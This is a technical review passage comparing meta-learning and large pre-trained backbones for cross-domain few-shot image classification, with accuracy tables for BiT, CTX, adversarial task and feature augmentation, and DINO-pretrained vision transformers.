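BiT's figures for the last three rows are uncertain by 4 to 5 points because each comes from 60 tasks, compared with 600 for CTX. The drawings result is therefore a tie. CTX, a much smaller meta-learner, beats BiT by 8 points on characters and 11 on traffic signs, even though BiT was trained on over 200 times as many images. CTX trails BiT by 24 points on birds.

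More pre-training data helps most when it covers the target domain. Dumoulin and colleagues removed every class related to birds, aircraft or fungi from JFT, about 3% of the images, and trained a 50-layer BiT on the rest. Bird accuracy fell from 92.50% to 79.22% and aircraft accuracy from 87.13% to 73.09%, but fungi accuracy fell by only a point. Removing exact copies of test images had no effect. A network of the same size trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, which include birds, scored 90.82% on birds, well above the BiT trained on almost 300 million images without them.

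### Meta-learners with harder training tasks

Two replies to Guo and colleagues put meta-learners back ahead. Wang and Deng (2021), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation*, argued that meta-learners fail on new datasets because their training tasks are too alike. Their aim is a network that does well on the worst task distribution within some distance ρ of the source distribution $\mathcal{T}_0$:

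$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{D(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{T}_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\,[L(T;\theta)].$$

Here L is the query loss after adaptation and D measures the distance between task distributions. Researchers cannot search all such distributions, so they approximate the search one task at a time.

1. Draw a source task. Some of the time, pass all its images through a random filter that changes their texture but keeps their shapes.
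2. Keep the labels fixed and alter the pixels by 5 or 10 gradient steps, each in the direction that raises the loss: $X_i = X_{i-1} + \beta\,\nabla_X L(X_{i-1}, Y;\theta)$.
3. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered task.

They then fine-tuned both sides on the same data for each target task, the support images and 15 altered copies per class. The table shows results for two meta-learners at each stage. The graph network passes information between support and query images along learned connections. All figures are 5-way 5-shot accuracies for a ResNet-10 trained on mini-ImageNet, with uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.5 points.

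| Method | CUB | Crop diseases | Satellite | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning | 63.76 | 89.84 | 81.59 | 49.51 | 25.37 |
| Relation network | 56.77 | 72.86 | 65.56 | 38.60 | 24.07 |
| with harder tasks | 59.36 | 78.20 | 71.02 | 40.38 | 24.43 |
| with harder tasks and fine-tuning | 66.18 | 90.80 | 81.92 | 46.99 | 25.69 |
| Graph network | 62.87 | 83.12 | 78.69 | 42.54 | 23.87 |
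| with harder tasks | 66.22 | 90.59 | 83.75 | 44.91 | 24.32 |
| with harder tasks and fine-tuning | 69.83 | 95.44 | 89.64 | 49.79 | 25.08 |

For the relation network, the harder tasks added 0.4 to 5.5 points and fine-tuning added 1.3 to 12.6. Most of its recovery therefore came from fine-tuning, the step that Guo and colleagues had recommended. The graph network's results support meta-learning more strongly. When trained on the harder tasks, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on birds, crops and satellite images even before it was fine-tuned itself, and afterwards it led by 6 to 8 points. On skin lesions and chest X-rays it was level with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because small changes to the pixels of mini-ImageNet photographs don't produce anything that resembles an X-ray.

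The set-up also differs from the earlier comparisons in that the meta-learners began from a backbone that had already been pre-trained in the ordinary way on mini-ImageNet. The comparison was therefore between pre-training followed by fine-tuning and the same two stages with meta-training in between. Wang and Deng do not report results for meta-learners trained without the harder tasks and then fine-tuned, so it is unclear how much their augmentation contributes once fine-tuning follows it.

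*Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (Hu and Ma, 2022) alters the features instead of the pixels. After each batch normalisation layer, the method multiplies every feature channel by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. It tunes these numbers to make the altered features as different as possible from the originals, while the backbone learns to make the two sets indistinguishable. With fine-tuning, Hu and Ma's graph network scored 70.33% on birds, 95.66% on crops and 24.96% on chest X-rays, almost the same as Wang and Deng's. Both papers report identical accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning, so Hu and Ma's results are not a new test of that baseline.

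The baseline looks sound on the four targets that Guo and colleagues also used, where their fine-tuning scores are within 2.6 points of it. On birds, Nakamura and Harada had done better in 2019, reaching 71.83% by fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18. That score is higher than those of all the meta-learners in these two papers, but their network was deeper, so the difference may come from the backbone.

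### Pre-training, meta-training and fine-tuning together

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, treated pre-training, meta-training and fine-tuning as stages of one procedure. Pre-training uses outside images without labels, by default with DINO, which teaches the network to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same ImageNet picture. Meta-training then follows prototypical networks, with distance measured by the angle between vectors. If the target dataset is unfamiliar, fine-tuning updates the whole backbone to reduce errors in classifying altered copies of the support images by their distance to the class averages.

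The next table shows results from the first two stages, without fine-tuning. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS figures are 5-way 5-shot accuracies. In the last column, the networks that had meta-training learned from eight of the ten datasets in Meta-Dataset.

| Backbone | Pre-training | Meta-training | mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | Meta-Dataset |
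|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | yes | 73.7 | 70.2 | 63.3 |
| Small ViT | none | yes | 49.1 | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| Small ViT | DINO | none | 97.0 | 79.8 | 67.4 |
| Small ViT | DINO | yes | 98.0 | 92.5 | 78.4 |

The ViT learns poorly from a small benchmark alone, and pre-training raised its scores by 26 to 49 points. Meta-training then added 1 point on mini-ImageNet, 13 on CIFAR-FS and 11 on Meta-Dataset. The mini-ImageNet scores may be inflated, because its test images are part of ImageNet and the backbone had already seen those kinds of object without their labels. Hu and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since a larger ViT with CLIP pre-training scored 98.1%. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and its images came from a different collection, but that collection must still have included many of the same kinds of object.

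A strong backbone also changed the ranking of the classification rules. On CIFAR-FS, Lee, Maji and colleagues had found that the SVM head and class averages scored within a point of each other with a 12-layer network. With the pre-trained ViT, class averages scored 92.5% and the SVM head 84.1%. The SVM head did no better than it had on a small ResNet-12 (85.0%), so the shared training schedule may not have suited it.

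### How much accuracy has risen since the small networks of 2021

Hu and colleagues tested their full procedure on the target datasets used by Guo and colleagues. For birds and flowers, the closest match to the tests by Zhou and colleagues is a 2024 experiment in which Lafargue and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINO's features. All figures below are 5-way 5-shot accuracies, and all the small networks were trained on mini-ImageNet.

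| Target | Small meta-learned network | Large pre-trained backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65.21 (Meta-RKHS-II) | 92.06 | 26.9 |
| VGG Flowers | 78.25 (Meta-RKHS-II) | 97.48 | 19.2 |
| Crop diseases | 79.72 (prototypical networks) | 92.96 | 13.2 |
| Satellite | 73.29 (prototypical networks) | 85.98 | 12.7 |
| Skin lesions | 39.57 (prototypical networks) | 50.12 | 10.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 24.05 (prototypical networks) | 27.27 | 3.2 |

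MAML trained on FC-100 scored 41.72% on the bird tasks, about 50 points below the best backbone. The comparisons are approximate because the class splits and image sizes differ. For birds and flowers, part of the improvement comes from overlap with the large networks' pre-training data. Hu and colleagues point out that CUB shares classes with ImageNet, and the JFT experiment shows how much a bird test can depend on birds in the pre-training data.

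The last four rows also overstate the backbone's benefit, because the prototypical networks were not fine-tuned. Compared with the fine-tuned ResNet-10 of Guo and colleagues, the gains shrink to 6.9 points on satellite images, 3.7 on crops, 2.0 on skin lesions and 1.3 on chest X-rays. With 50 images per class, the gains rise to 7.0 points on skin lesions and 5.9 on chest X-rays. A large backbone seems to need more labelled images before it helps on medical images.

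### Rank reversals with strong backbones

Even with better backbones, the ranking of models still changes from one dataset to another. Hu and colleagues put a ResNet-50 and a small ViT through the same three stages of training. On 5-shot tasks, the ResNet-50 scored 3.2 points higher on satellite images and 2.1 higher on crops, but 6.3 lower on skin lesions. After meta-training on ImageNet alone, their ResNet-50 scored 10.9 points higher than CTX on photographs of textures and 8.6 lower on birds.

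These comparisons change the architecture or the pre-training along with everything else. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues keeps the network fixed and changes only the adaptation rule. They meta-trained a small ViT, pre-trained with DINO, on eight of the ten datasets, leaving out traffic signs and MSCOCO. They then tested it using class averages alone and using class averages after fine-tuning. The average accuracies for the eight familiar datasets are calculated by subtraction from the published averages.

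| Adaptation to the support set | Eight familiar datasets | Two unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, no fine-tuning | 84.1 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning, step size 0.01 everywhere | 76.8 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning, step size chosen for each dataset | 85.0 | 75.7 |

On the same strong backbone, fine-tuning with a fixed step size scores 17.6 points higher than no fine-tuning on unfamiliar datasets but 7.3 points lower on familiar ones, so which works better depends on how far the target dataset is from the training data. Choosing the step size separately for each dataset, with zero as an option, removes the drop on familiar ones. However, this requires five extra labelled tasks from each target dataset, which someone with only a single support set does not have.
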